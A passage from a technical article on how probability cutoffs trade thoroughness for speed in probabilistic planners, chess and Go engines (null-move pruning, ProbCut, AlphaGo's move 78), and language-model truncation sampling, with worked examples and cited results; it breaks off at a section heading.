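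Success rates also leave out wasted actions. In the pitch-and-catch domain, the all-outcomes version succeeded more than twice as often as FPG, but its successful trials took an average of 588 actions, compared with 20 for FPG. In the blocks domain, it took about twice as many actions as a planner that solved every problem.

### Which problems defeat a replanner?

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to define the problems on which determinization loses something important. They called these problems *probabilistically interesting*. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, an informal summary of their argument, gives three criteria:

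- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The planner's choice of action affects which path it ends up on. If only luck separates the paths, no planner can do better than another.
- There is a dead end that the planner can avoid, but not trivially. Somewhere on the way to the goal, two actions both leave a chance of success, and one of them is more likely to lead to the dead end.

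Their simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall, while calling for help is certain to work but adds a step. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome chooses to climb down because its model leaves out the fall. A planner that keeps all outcomes but looks for the shortest plan makes the same choice. If the climber falls, neither planner can recover by replanning.

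A third determinization keeps some information about probability. Like the all-outcomes version, it turns every outcome into a separate action, but it assigns each action a cost of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the single most probable path to the goal. The climb has a cost of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ and calling for help has a cost of 0, so this planner correctly chooses to call for help.

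Planning for one outcome can still fail on a tire problem. Suppose a short road has three hops with a 10% chance of a flat on each, and no spares. The trip succeeds with probability $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$. A longer road has five hops with the same chance of a flat on each, but every stop has a spare and changing the tire always works, so the trip always succeeds. All three determinizations choose the short road. Two choose it because it has fewer hops. The third chooses it because the most probable path along the long road, with no flats, has a probability of only $0.9^5 = 59\%$. The other 41% of trips on that road also reach the goal, after one or more tire changes, but the planner compares only single paths, so it doesn't add their probabilities to the 59%.

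The three criteria don't cover every failure. The 2006 travel domain has no dead ends, so it isn't probabilistically interesting in this sense, yet the most-likely-outcome version failed on nearly all of it. It failed because of an obstacle that existed only in the simplified version, since the real problem allowed unlimited attempts. The criteria also don't measure wasted effort. For example, the all-outcomes version may make ten attempts where two reliable steps would be enough.

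### Planning for several sampled futures

*Hindsight optimization* still uses a fast deterministic planner, but it samples the random results according to their probabilities instead of letting the planner choose them. It samples these results in advance for every step up to some horizon. Each set of samples is one possible future, in which every action has a known result. For each action available now, the method plans from the resulting state in every sampled future and averages the costs. It then takes the action with the lowest average cost.

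In the tire example, the short road fails in about 27% of the sampled futures and the long road in none, so a planner that counts successes takes the long road. The two roads would look equally safe if none of the sampled futures had a flat on the short road, but with 20 futures the chance of that is only about 0.2%.

The method is faster than an exact solution because it reverses the order of two operations. If $F$ is a future, $\pi$ a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and $C$ the resulting cost, the true value of a state and the hindsight value are

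$$V^* = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_F[C(F,\pi)], \qquad V^{\text{Hind}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\min_\pi C(F,\pi)\right].$$

The true value is calculated for a single policy that must do well on average across all futures. The hindsight value is calculated using a different plan for each future, chosen with full knowledge of what will happen, so it is never higher than the true value. This makes the method too optimistic about choices that depend on luck. Suppose two short roads without spares start at the same fork, and flats on them are independent. At least one of the roads is clear in 92.7% of futures, so the fork looks 92.7% safe. But a driver has to pick a road without knowing which is clear, and succeeds 72.9% of the time.

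Hindsight optimization is also slow, because it calls the deterministic planner for each combination of action, result and future. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, 2010) presented three improvements. The planner evaluates only actions that begin a plan in at least one sampled future. It also reuses the opening steps shared by all the plans for the chosen action, and adds a plan from the all-outcomes determinization to the sampled ones.

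They compared the improved planner with the original hindsight planner and the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan, using 20 futures per decision. The table shows successes out of 30 trials for each problem. The last four problems come from Little and Thiebaux's set, and the tire problems are in increasing order of size.

| Problem | FF-Replan | Hindsight | Improved hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
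| Exploding blocks, 2004 | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| Tires without assistance, 2004 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Travel, 2004 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Climber | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Tires, size 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Tires, size 10 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Tires, size 17 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

FF-Replan's 19 successes on the climber problem are about as many as expected from a planner that always takes the 60% chance. Sampling futures clearly helps with dead ends. However, the original hindsight planner succeeded 365 times in total on the 20 problems from 2004, compared with 414 for FF-Replan, because it ran out of time on problems in which nothing irreversible could happen.

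On the 2004 problems, the improved planner succeeded 468 times, compared with 532 for the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan in the earlier tests. On the 2006 problems, it succeeded in 2,435 of 4,050 trials, while the success rates in the earlier table correspond to about 3,100 successes for the all-outcomes version. The machines and time limits differed, so these totals aren't strictly comparable. The improved planner's 2004 total included 40 more successes on exploding blocks, tires and a version of the Tower of Hanoi, but 104 fewer on large block-stacking problems and a file-sorting problem. A planner that is better at avoiding dead ends can therefore do worse overall if it is slower and most problems have no dead ends.

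Evaluating only actions that begin some plan is a form of pruning. It skipped more than 80% of the available actions in the box-delivery domain and nearly 90% in the random one. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues also describe how it can discard the best action. Suppose one safe action leads to the goal in two steps, and several risky ones reach it in one step half the time and are otherwise fatal. In any given future, the planner chooses a risky action that works, and begins with the safe one only if every risky action fails. With five risky actions, this happens in one future out of 32, so the safe action begins a plan in at least one of 20 futures only 47% of the time. With ten risky actions, that falls to about 2%.

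### Extending the plan before setting out

RFF, the winner of the 2008 competition, does most of its replanning in advance. As Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter describe in *RFF*, it first keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and uses FF to find a path to the goal. It then looks up the other possible outcomes of each planned action in the original problem, some of which lead to states for which it has no instructions yet. RFF simulates the plan many times to estimate the probability of reaching such a state. If the estimate exceeds a threshold $\rho$, RFF runs FF again from each of these states, and it repeats the process until the estimate is at or below $\rho$.

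Suppose a plan has ten actions, each with a 10% chance of an unexpected result, and every recovery path rejoins the original plan without adding steps. The first plan has a 65% chance of leaving the planner without instructions. Adding a recovery path for each possible first surprise reduces this to 26%, the chance of at least two surprises. Two more rounds reduce it to 7% and then 1.3%. With a threshold of 5%, RFF would stop at 1.3%.

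This probability threshold limits the chance of having to replan, not the chance of missing the goal. A planner that has to replan may lose only a little time. In the tire example, however, the states without instructions are those in which the car is stranded on the short road. With a threshold of 30%, RFF would accept the short road immediately, since the chance of a flat is 27.1%. With a threshold below 27.1%, it would call FF to find a recovery path that doesn't exist. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that RFF did not yet handle dead ends.

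The official 2008 results are consistent with that limitation. RFF succeeded in 58 of 450 trials with exploding blocks, and the improved hindsight planner later succeeded in 214. RFF did better with ordinary blocks, succeeding in 364 trials compared with the hindsight planner's 270. Across seven domains, the hindsight planner had 1,827 successes and RFF had 1,258, although the two again ran on different machines with different time limits.

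### Allowing for a few surprises

A *reduced model* keeps more of the uncertainty than a determinized one but less than the full problem. One way to build it is to treat one or a few outcomes of each action as normal and the rest as exceptions. The planner prepares for up to $k$ exceptions and assumes that no more will happen. With $k=0$ and one normal outcome per action, this is the same as determinization. Increasing $k$ adds states and makes the problem slower to solve.

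In the tire example, $k=1$ is enough. A single flat strands the car on the short road, so the model includes every way the trip can fail, and the planner chooses the long road. But suppose the car starts with one spare. Stranding it now takes two flats, which happens on the short road with probability 2.8%. A planner with $k=1$ ignores this possibility and treats both roads as safe. If it replans after the first flat, its new model again allows for one exception and so includes the danger, but by then the car is on the short road without a spare.

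The number of exceptions is only a rough substitute for probability. Two exceptions with a 40% chance each are far more likely to occur together than a single one with a 1% chance, yet a model that allows at most one exception ($k=1$) includes the single one and leaves out the pair.

### Looking for rare but important events

Any planner that samples futures has an implicit cutoff, because it will usually miss events much rarer than one in the number of samples. If a dead end occurs in 1% of futures, 20 samples all miss it 82% of the time. *Importance sampling* addresses this by drawing rare but important events more often than they really occur, and giving them less weight to compensate. If $p(F)$ is the true probability of a future and $q(F)$ the probability of drawing it, then

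$$\mathbb{E}_p[C(F)] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[C(F)\,\frac{p(F)}{q(F)}\right],$$

provided that $q$ is never zero where both the cost and $p$ are nonzero.

Suppose a route has a 0.1% chance of a crash that costs 10,000, and no other costs. Its expected cost is 10. If a planner estimates this by averaging 20 ordinary samples, it gets zero 98% of the time and at least 500 otherwise. If it instead samples a crash half the time and multiplies the crash's cost by $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, the estimates still average 10, but their standard deviation falls from 71 to about 2.2.

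Yoon, Ruml and colleagues consider it hard to work out from the description of a planning problem which events to sample more often. They instead add the all-outcomes plan to their sampled futures, an approach they liken to an automated version of importance sampling. FF finds a path to the goal however improbable it is, and the planner weights the corresponding future by its probability. This is why the improved planner solved the travel problem and the original didn't.

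But the search for a path to the goal finds only the rare events that help reach it, not rare explosions or flat tires. The improved and original planners had the same scores on exploding blocks and on the 2004 tire problem, where the danger was common enough for ordinary sampling to find it. Both planners would probably miss a much rarer dead end. To include it reliably, a designer would need to search separately for ways to fail or know where the danger lies.

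### Later competitions

PROST won the 2011 and 2014 competitions, according to *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024). The results page of ICAPS, the planning conference that hosts the competition, lists it first in the 2011 track for problems with yes-or-no variables. PROST simulates many random continuations from the current state and runs more of them for actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It therefore considers several outcomes of each action, although it limits how far ahead it looks. It gets its initial estimates of how good each action is from a determinized version of the problem, with one outcome per action.

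DiSProD won the 2023 competition, which included problems with continuous quantities as well as discrete ones. It approximates the distribution of future states and rewards, gradually adjusts its planned actions to increase the expected reward, carries out the first action, then plans again. FF-Replan can't easily compete on these newer problems because they may involve simultaneous actions or changes that no action causes, such as a spreading wildfire, and the language it uses can't describe these.

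Replanning remains a standard baseline. Gimelfarb and colleagues' GurobiPlan determinizes a problem by replacing random quantities with their averages, then solves the result with commercial optimization software. Unlike keeping only the most likely outcome, averaging lets a small risk affect the calculation. A tire with a 10% chance of going flat would be modeled as 0.1 flat, but the model would then include neither the case where the tire is intact nor the case where the car is stranded.

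## What does a game engine gain and lose by skipping unpromising moves?

In the planning problems so far, chance decided the result of an action, but in chess or Go an opponent does, and a good opponent picks whatever is worst for the program. Programs that play these games, called game engines, search a tree of moves and replies that is far too large to examine in full. A chess position offers about 36 legal moves, so looking ten *plies* ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means examining about 3.7 quadrillion sequences. Skipping unpromising moves makes an engine much stronger overall, but it also makes the engine miss some moves that a complete search to the same depth would find.

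### Pruning with and without a guarantee

The basic method is *minimax* search. The engine follows every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scores the final positions with a quick evaluation function, which in chess mostly counts the pieces on each side. It then works backwards, assuming each player chooses the move that scores best for them.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose an engine has established that move A leaves it at least one pawn ahead, whatever the opponent replies. It then examines move B, and the first reply it tries leaves it two pawns behind. The engine can skip all the other replies to B, because the opponent chooses the reply and the others could only lower B's score further.

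During the search, the engine keeps two bounds. *Alpha* is the score that the player to move can already get elsewhere, and *beta* is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position by playing differently earlier. Jiang and Buro's *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess* states that the search returns the exact minimax score if it lies between the bounds, and otherwise a correct limit on it. This guarantee holds only for the chosen depth and evaluation function. If the engine tries the best moves first, alpha-beta reduces the 3.7 quadrillion sequences to about 120 million, and each further ply multiplies the work by about six instead of 36.

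Forward pruning has no such guarantee, and it hasn't always made programs stronger. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) recounts that until the mid-1970s most chess programs examined only moves that looked plausible. Programs that searched every move then began to beat them, because the selective programs kept missing tactics. Forward pruning came back in the early 1990s with a better way of choosing which moves to skip, and programs that used it won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until at least 2002.

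### Null moves and late moves

The better way was *null-move pruning*, which tests whether a position is so good that the player to move could skip a turn and still have the advantage.

1. The player to move passes, which the rules of chess don't allow. The engine omits this test if the player is in check or if the previous move was also a pass.
2. The engine searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If ten plies remain and the reduction $R$ is 2, it searches seven plies after the pass, compared with nine after a real move.
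3. If the score is still at least beta, the engine assumes that some real move would do at least as well, and it leaves the position without examining any.
4. Otherwise, it searches the real moves as usual.

*Late move reductions* rely on the order in which an engine tries moves.

1. The engine sorts the moves by how promising they look, for example by putting good captures first.
2. It searches the first few to the full depth.
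3. It searches the later ones to a smaller depth, and checks only whether any of them beats the best score so far.
4. If one does, the engine searches that move again to the full depth. It dismisses the others on the basis of the shallow search.

A late move whose benefit appears only beyond the reduced depth therefore never gets the deeper search that would reveal it.

### ProbCut: a shallow search predicts a deep one

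Neither of these techniques calculates a probability, but *ProbCut* does. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, describes how he developed it for Logistello, an Othello program that beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. ProbCut uses the fact that a shallow search and a deep search of the same position usually give similar scores. If $v_s$ is the shallow score and $v_d$ the deep one, then

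$$v_d = a\,v_s + b + e,$$

where $e$ is a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Buro estimated $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ from a large number of positions that he had searched to both depths. During a game, the engine runs the shallow search and calculates the predicted deep score, $a v_s + b$. It prunes the position if the prediction is at least $t\sigma$ above beta or at least $t\sigma$ below alpha.

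The distance $t\sigma$ works like the safety margin a chance-constrained vehicle keeps from a wall, except that the margin is measured from the bound. Buro's first version used a 4-ply search to predict the score of an 8-ply one, with $t = 1.5$. Under the Gaussian model, each cut then has at most a 6.7% chance that the deep score lies on the other side of the bound. The method sets no limit on the combined chance of error across all the cuts in a search. Buro chose $t$ because the program won games with it, not because 6.7% was an acceptable error rate.

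In a 70-game tournament, this version scored 74% against one that searched every move. An improved version, Multi-ProbCut, makes such predictions at several depths. It scored about 80% against the full search with equal time, and was about as strong with only a twenty-fifth of the time.

ProbCut did much less for chess. Jiang and Buro added it to Crafty, a strong engine that already used null moves. Chess scores are harder to predict, since a single capture can change them a lot. In the middle game, $\sigma$ was 0.82 pawns for the same two depths. With $t = 1.5$, a margin of more than a pawn, ProbCut didn't speed up the search. With $t = 1.0$, which permits an error in up to 16% of cuts, the engine reached 11.6 plies instead of 11.5 and played no better. With the best settings Jiang and Buro tried, Multi-ProbCut reached 12.0 plies and scored 59.4% over 64 games. The gain was small, most likely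 because null moves had already removed many of the same positions. When they switched null moves off for both sides, plain ProbCut won its match 40–24.

They also found that in about one in 1,000 positions, the shallow search missed a checkmate that the deep search found. Crafty represents checkmate by an arbitrary large number, so they left these cases out when they fitted the model. Leaving them out is reasonable when fitting a line, but it means the 6.7% and 16% figures don't account for the most serious errors.

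### Realization-probability search

A planner can also apply a probability cutoff to whole sequences of moves. Tsuruoka, Yokoyama and Chikayama (2002) did this for shogi in *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability*. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board, so there are many more moves to consider. The algorithm gives each move a probability based on its category, such as a recapture or a check. To estimate these probabilities, they used 600 professional games and counted the positions in which a move of each category was available, and how often the player chose one. Recaptures that gained material had a probability of 58% to 89%, while captures that lost material had a probability of 2%.

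The *realization probability* of a position is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it, and the engine stops following a sequence once this product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 2,048, the engine stops after 12 plies if each move has a probability of 50%, but after only three if each has a probability of 5%.

In a bad position, stopping early can make an improbable move look attractive because the search ends before it reaches the loss. If a move appears to be the best so far, the engine therefore searches it again as though its probability were 50%.

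In 200 games against a version of the same engine that used null moves and several other selective techniques, the new version won 71% with equal time and 55% with half the time. Tsuruoka and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook a tricky move that seems unrealistic at first glance, but they think the time saved outweighs this risk. The probabilities are based on what professionals usually play, so the engine spends little time on strong moves of a kind that professionals rarely choose.

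### How much strength does pruning add?

Laukkanen (2025), in *Only alphabeta engine*, asked other programmers how strong a chess engine could be without unsafe pruning. Richard Delorme replied with figures for his engine, Dumb, in which unsafe pruning adds about 450 Elo points. Chess programmers use Elo points to measure playing strength. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 450 to about 93%.

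| Technique | What the engine does | Gain in Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Late move reductions | Searches later moves less deeply | 259 Elo |
| Null-move pruning | Leaves a position that is good enough even after a pass | 92 Elo |
| Razoring | Checks only captures when the score is far too low | 50 Elo |
| Late move pruning | Skips the last moves in the order | 27 Elo |
| Futility pruning | Skips moves that are unlikely to make up a large gap in the score | 18 Elo |
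| ProbCut | Uses a shallow search to predict a deep one | 8 Elo |

These figures come from a single engine, which Delorme calls simple, and he doesn't say how many games they are based on. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, have published better-documented tests. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) reproduces a note by Joost VandeVondele, who switched off each part of the search in turn and measured the effect over 60,000 games. In an update based on 20,000 games, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), he estimated that futility pruning adds about 50 Elo and a step that prunes moves at shallow depth adds about 200, with an error of about ±3 Elo. Pope's *Null move* quotes a comment in the Stockfish code that gives a value of about 40 Elo for the null-move step.

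Switching off one technique at a time probably understates their combined effect. The *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an informal set of notes, says that when one rule is missing, others often prune the same moves. Another participant in Laukkanen's discussion, who posts as syzygy, removed what he believed were all the unsafe rules from a version of Stockfish. The resulting engine, which he named Cripplefish, tested 800 Elo weaker, equivalent to an expected score of about 1%.

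Pruning helps an engine by letting it search deeper, not by improving the search at a given depth. In the same discussion, an engine developer recalls that his engine was perhaps 200 Elo stronger without pruning when both versions searched ten plies, but he notes that a pruning engine only needs to search two or three plies deeper to win. According to the Stockfish notes, each further ply multiplies Stockfish's work by only about 1.35 to 1.7. Ten times as much computation therefore gives it four to eight more plies, compared with about 1.3 for perfectly ordered alpha-beta without forward pruning.

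IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not use null moves. Its designers explain, in a passage quoted by syzygy, that they wanted "insurance" against simple errors and didn't find the early research on pruning convincing. Deep Blue searched every move to an average depth of 12.2 plies in three minutes, and promising lines further, but it needed special hardware that examined 200 million positions a second.

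### Zugzwang and hidden tactics

Null-move pruning assumes that having the move is an advantage. This fails in *zugzwang*, where every move makes the player's position worse. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, and Black has only a king on d8. If it is Black's turn, the king has to step aside and White's pawn becomes a queen. If Black could pass, the game would be a draw. An engine that tests a pass here scores the position as at least a draw for Black, and may prune it even though Black is losing.

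Zugzwang is rare in the middle game but common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so chess engines usually switch null moves off there. The code Pope quotes allows the null-move test only if the player to move has a piece other than the king and pawns. In Othello, zugzwang is so common that null moves don't work at all, which is partly why ProbCut did so well in that game.

The reduced depth causes a separate problem, because a threat may lie just beyond it. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's verified null-move pruning addresses both problems. The first time a position along a path passes the null-move test, the engine reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the real moves anyway. Further down that branch, it prunes as soon as a position passes the test. The extra search may find a threat that the shallower one missed. If no real move reaches beta even though the pass did, the position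 is a zugzwang, and the engine restores the original depth and searches again.

They tested this on their research engine, Genesis. The table shows the search size and the number of correct solutions for 138 tactical positions at a depth of ten plies, then for two sets of positions with a forced checkmate.

| Method | Positions searched (138 tests) | Solved, of 138 | Mates in 4, of 434 | Mates in 5, of 353 |
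|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $R=1$ | 11.04 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| Standard, $R=2$ | 1.89 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
| Standard, $R=3$ | 0.86 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| Verified, $R=3$ | 1.45 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

Standard pruning with $R=2$, the usual setting at the time, missed 17% of the mates in five, while the verified version missed less than 4%. The verified version also examined 23% fewer positions than $R=2$ in the tactical test, because its null-move searches are one ply shallower, which saves more work than verification adds. This advantage grew with depth, and on a larger set of 869 positions searched to 11 plies, the verified version examined about half as many positions as $R=2$. At nine plies, however, it solved 60 of the 138 positions, while $R=2$ solved 62.

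David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, so these results mainly measure hidden tactics and give little evidence about zugzwang. In 100 games between two versions of Genesis, the version with verified pruning scored 68.5 points against the version with $R=2$.

Later experience is less encouraging. An engine author in the forum thread *verified null move* tried many settings on a computer cluster and found none that gained Elo. The losses shrank only as he made verification run less often and use less computation, and at best the engine played as well as it did without verification. Another programmer, in *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, says that verification helps with specially chosen problems but has little effect on playing strength, since zugzwang is relatively rare. Genesis may have benefited more because David-Tabibi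 and Netanyahu kept its other safeguards against missed tactics simple, to make differences between the methods easier to see.

A solver of chess problems and a tournament player may therefore want different amounts of pruning. In *Enhanced Realization Probability Search*, Winands and Björnsson (2008) tested both uses in Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces. They added realization-probability search to MIA, a world-class program that already used null moves. The new version scored 62.5% over 600 games against the original. But on 286 positions with a forced win, it solved only 130, while the original solved 186 under the same limit on the number of positions searched.

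Winands and Björnsson then made two changes. The engine no longer sharply reduced its search of the first five moves in its order, which protects strong moves of an improbable type. It also searched a surprisingly good move to an intermediate depth before searching it to full depth, which saves time on weak moves that only looked good. With both changes, the engine solved 215 positions and scored 72.2% against the original. Much of the loss in tactical strength came from how the rule treated improbable moves, and the changes removed that part of the loss without giving up the gain in playing strength.

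Misjudged *fortresses* are harder to attribute to pruning. In a fortress, the weaker side can't win but can keep the stronger side out indefinitely. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as essentially a certain win over Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match. McShane doesn't say that pruning caused the misjudgment. Unless the evaluation function recognized the fortress, a search that skipped no moves might well have failed too, because it would have had to look dozens of moves ahead to find that the stronger side makes no progress.

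### AlphaGo and move 78

Go has many more moves per turn than chess, and simple evaluation functions work badly in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. Google DeepMind says the policy network selects the next move to play and the value network predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the system on games by human experts, then had it play against versions of itself.

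In this type of search, the policy network provides a *prior*, a probability for each move before the search has examined it. The engine runs many simulations, each of which follows one path down the tree. At every position along the path, a typical version of the rule takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took move $a$, $P(a)$ is its prior, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of simulations through the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried.

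A low prior acts as a soft cutoff. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has concentrated on a move with a prior of 50%, whose average result is 0.1 above the starting value for untried moves. The search first tries a move with a prior of 1% after about 190 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.01% after about a million. With unlimited time, it would try every move with a nonzero prior. In practice, a position several moves ahead receives only a small share of the simulations, so the search may never consider an improbable reply there.

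In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and won the first three. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that in the fourth game, which Lee won, his move 78 impressed the commentators and disrupted the program's play. AlphaGo won the last game, and *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2016), gives the final score as 4–1.

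DeepMind's account, which Google published after the match, gives move 78 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". It gives the same figure for the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Both figures are probably rounded, and the account doesn't explain how DeepMind calculated them.

DeepMind gave no cause for AlphaGo's error in its account, saying only that the team would spend the next few weeks studying the games. The account therefore doesn't establish that AlphaGo lost because its search ignored an improbable move. During the game, Hassabis posted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87", according to us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* (2016). In another post, reported by WGBH, he placed the mistake at move 79.

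A low prior could explain why AlphaGo hadn't prepared for move 78. It doesn't directly explain a mistake at move 79, because by then Lee had played the move and AlphaGo could search from the position that resulted. The search may have neglected important moves further ahead, or the value network may have misjudged the new position, or both. Move 37 also shows that a probability of 1 in 10,000 didn't always stop AlphaGo from finding a move, at least if the figure came from the network that guided its search. But AlphaGo was choosing its own move there and could give that position its full thinking time. Before Lee played move 78, it was only one of many possible replies further down the tree. (A later section covers opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat Go programs.)

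## What is lost when a language model discards its least likely words?

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. Truncation sampling removes the tokens below a cutoff and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. A removed token cannot appear at that point in the text, whereas a low prior in AlphaGo's search delayed a move without ruling it out. Truncation can keep a text coherent when sampling would otherwise be too random, but it also rules out some of the words that human writers choose.

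### Rules for setting the cutoff

Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1%. The common rules cut this list at different points.

- *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k=3$ it keeps three, and removes 15% of the probability.
- *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, starts with the most likely token and adds others in order until their total reaches $p$. With $p=0.9$ it keeps four, because the first three add up to only 85%. Holtzman and colleagues introduced this rule in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019).
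- *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 5% and four tokens remain. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, presented this rule.
- *Epsilon sampling* sets a fixed probability floor, $\varepsilon$. With a floor of 2% it keeps five tokens.
- *Eta sampling* also uses a floor, but lowers it when the probability is spread over many tokens.

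Hewitt, Manning and Liang define the eta floor in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) as

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. In the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the second term is about 0.036, so the floor stays at 2% and the same five tokens remain.

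The epsilon and eta floors differ when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Suppose 2,000 tokens are equally likely, at 0.05% each, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0009 (0.09%), a typical value. Epsilon sampling rejects all of them, and the software has to fall back on a single token. The eta floor drops to 0.0015% and keeps them all. Top-k with $k=10$ would keep ten, chosen arbitrarily.

### Why models need a cutoff

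A language model gives almost every token some probability, including tokens that make no sense in context. Holtzman and colleagues blame the poor quality of text sampled from the full distribution on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up too often.

If 0.5% of the probability at each step is spread evenly over 50,000 bad tokens, each has a probability of one in ten million. But assuming the draws are independent, a text of 500 tokens contains at least one bad token with probability $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%. A cutoff that removed nine-tenths of the bad probability would reduce this to about 22%. A bad token can also make the rest of the text worse, because the model bases every later prediction on the text so far.

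Hewitt and colleagues call truncation "desmoothing" because they treat a model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one that gives every token a little probability. On this account, a token whose probability is higher than the nearly uniform part could produce must have some real chance of coming next. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable threshold guarantees every sampled token a nonzero true probability. For example, if a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.05 percentage points, every token it gives a probability above 0.05% is a genuine possibility. The guarantee doesn't cover tokens below the threshold, so truncation may discard good ones.

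### The human words below the cutoff

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation rules remove the token a human writer chose. They ran five open models over 5,261 human-written passages from fiction, Wikipedia and news, and checked each token against the cutoff. Top-k with $k=10$ would have removed about 18% of these tokens. Top-k with $k=50$, or top-p at 0.9, would have removed about 8%.

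Probability floors excluded fewer. The table comes from a second analysis of the same passages, with slightly different figures for the other rules.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
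| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |

The floors do better than top-p at 0.9 partly because they remove less probability. Top-p at 0.95 removes about as much probability as the lowest floor and excludes nearly as few human tokens, but it keeps more than twice as many tokens.

A floor is more efficient than top-p because it never keeps a very unlikely token at one position while removing a likelier one at another. Suppose the model gives one token 89% and divides the remaining 11% among tokens with 0.02% each. Top-p at 0.9 adds 50 of those tokens to reach 90%, whereas a floor of 0.03% adds none. At another position, where many tokens are plausible, top-p can discard tokens with a probability of 0.1% each because it has already reached 90%, while the floor keeps them.

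The excluded tokens are disproportionately parts of content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test with three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, top-k with $k=10$ excluded 42% of the tokens in content words but 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With $k=50$, it excluded 24% and 3%. Writers usually have more freedom in choosing a noun than an article, so the model probably spreads its probability over more candidates for a noun.

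Overall, human writers chose tokens from the removed part of the distribution about as often as the models predicted, so this tail is not just noise. For example, top-p at 0.9 removed about 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human choices. But Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this match doesn't show that the models are accurate, since the models could still assign the probability to the wrong tokens within the tail.

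They also tested whether the difference makes machine text easy to recognize. They generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 settings, then trained classifiers on how predictable each text is to another language model and how varied its word sequences are. Given one human and one machine text, the classifiers picked out the machine text about 97% of the time on average. Looser cutoffs made machine text slightly harder to recognize. For top-k, raising $k$ from 1 to 15 reduced the rate of correct identification from 98.8% to 92.4%.

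This doesn't show that truncation is the main cause, because the settings differed in other ways and the software's defaults sometimes added more truncation. A cleaner test applied each rule on its own to two models. For Qwen2-7B, the rules that excluded fewer human tokens also made the text harder to detect, and the best floor lowered the ranking accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with top-p. The results for GPT2-XL were mixed, and one floor that excluded fewer human tokens made detection slightly easier.

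Text that is harder to detect is not necessarily better. In 300 human ratings, quality had no significant correlation with the classifier's score for how machine-like a text was. The study covers only English passages of up to 256 tokens and models with at most 11 billion parameters, and it didn't test min-p. It also counts every excluded word as a loss, although a good synonym may have remained available.

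### When does truncation help?

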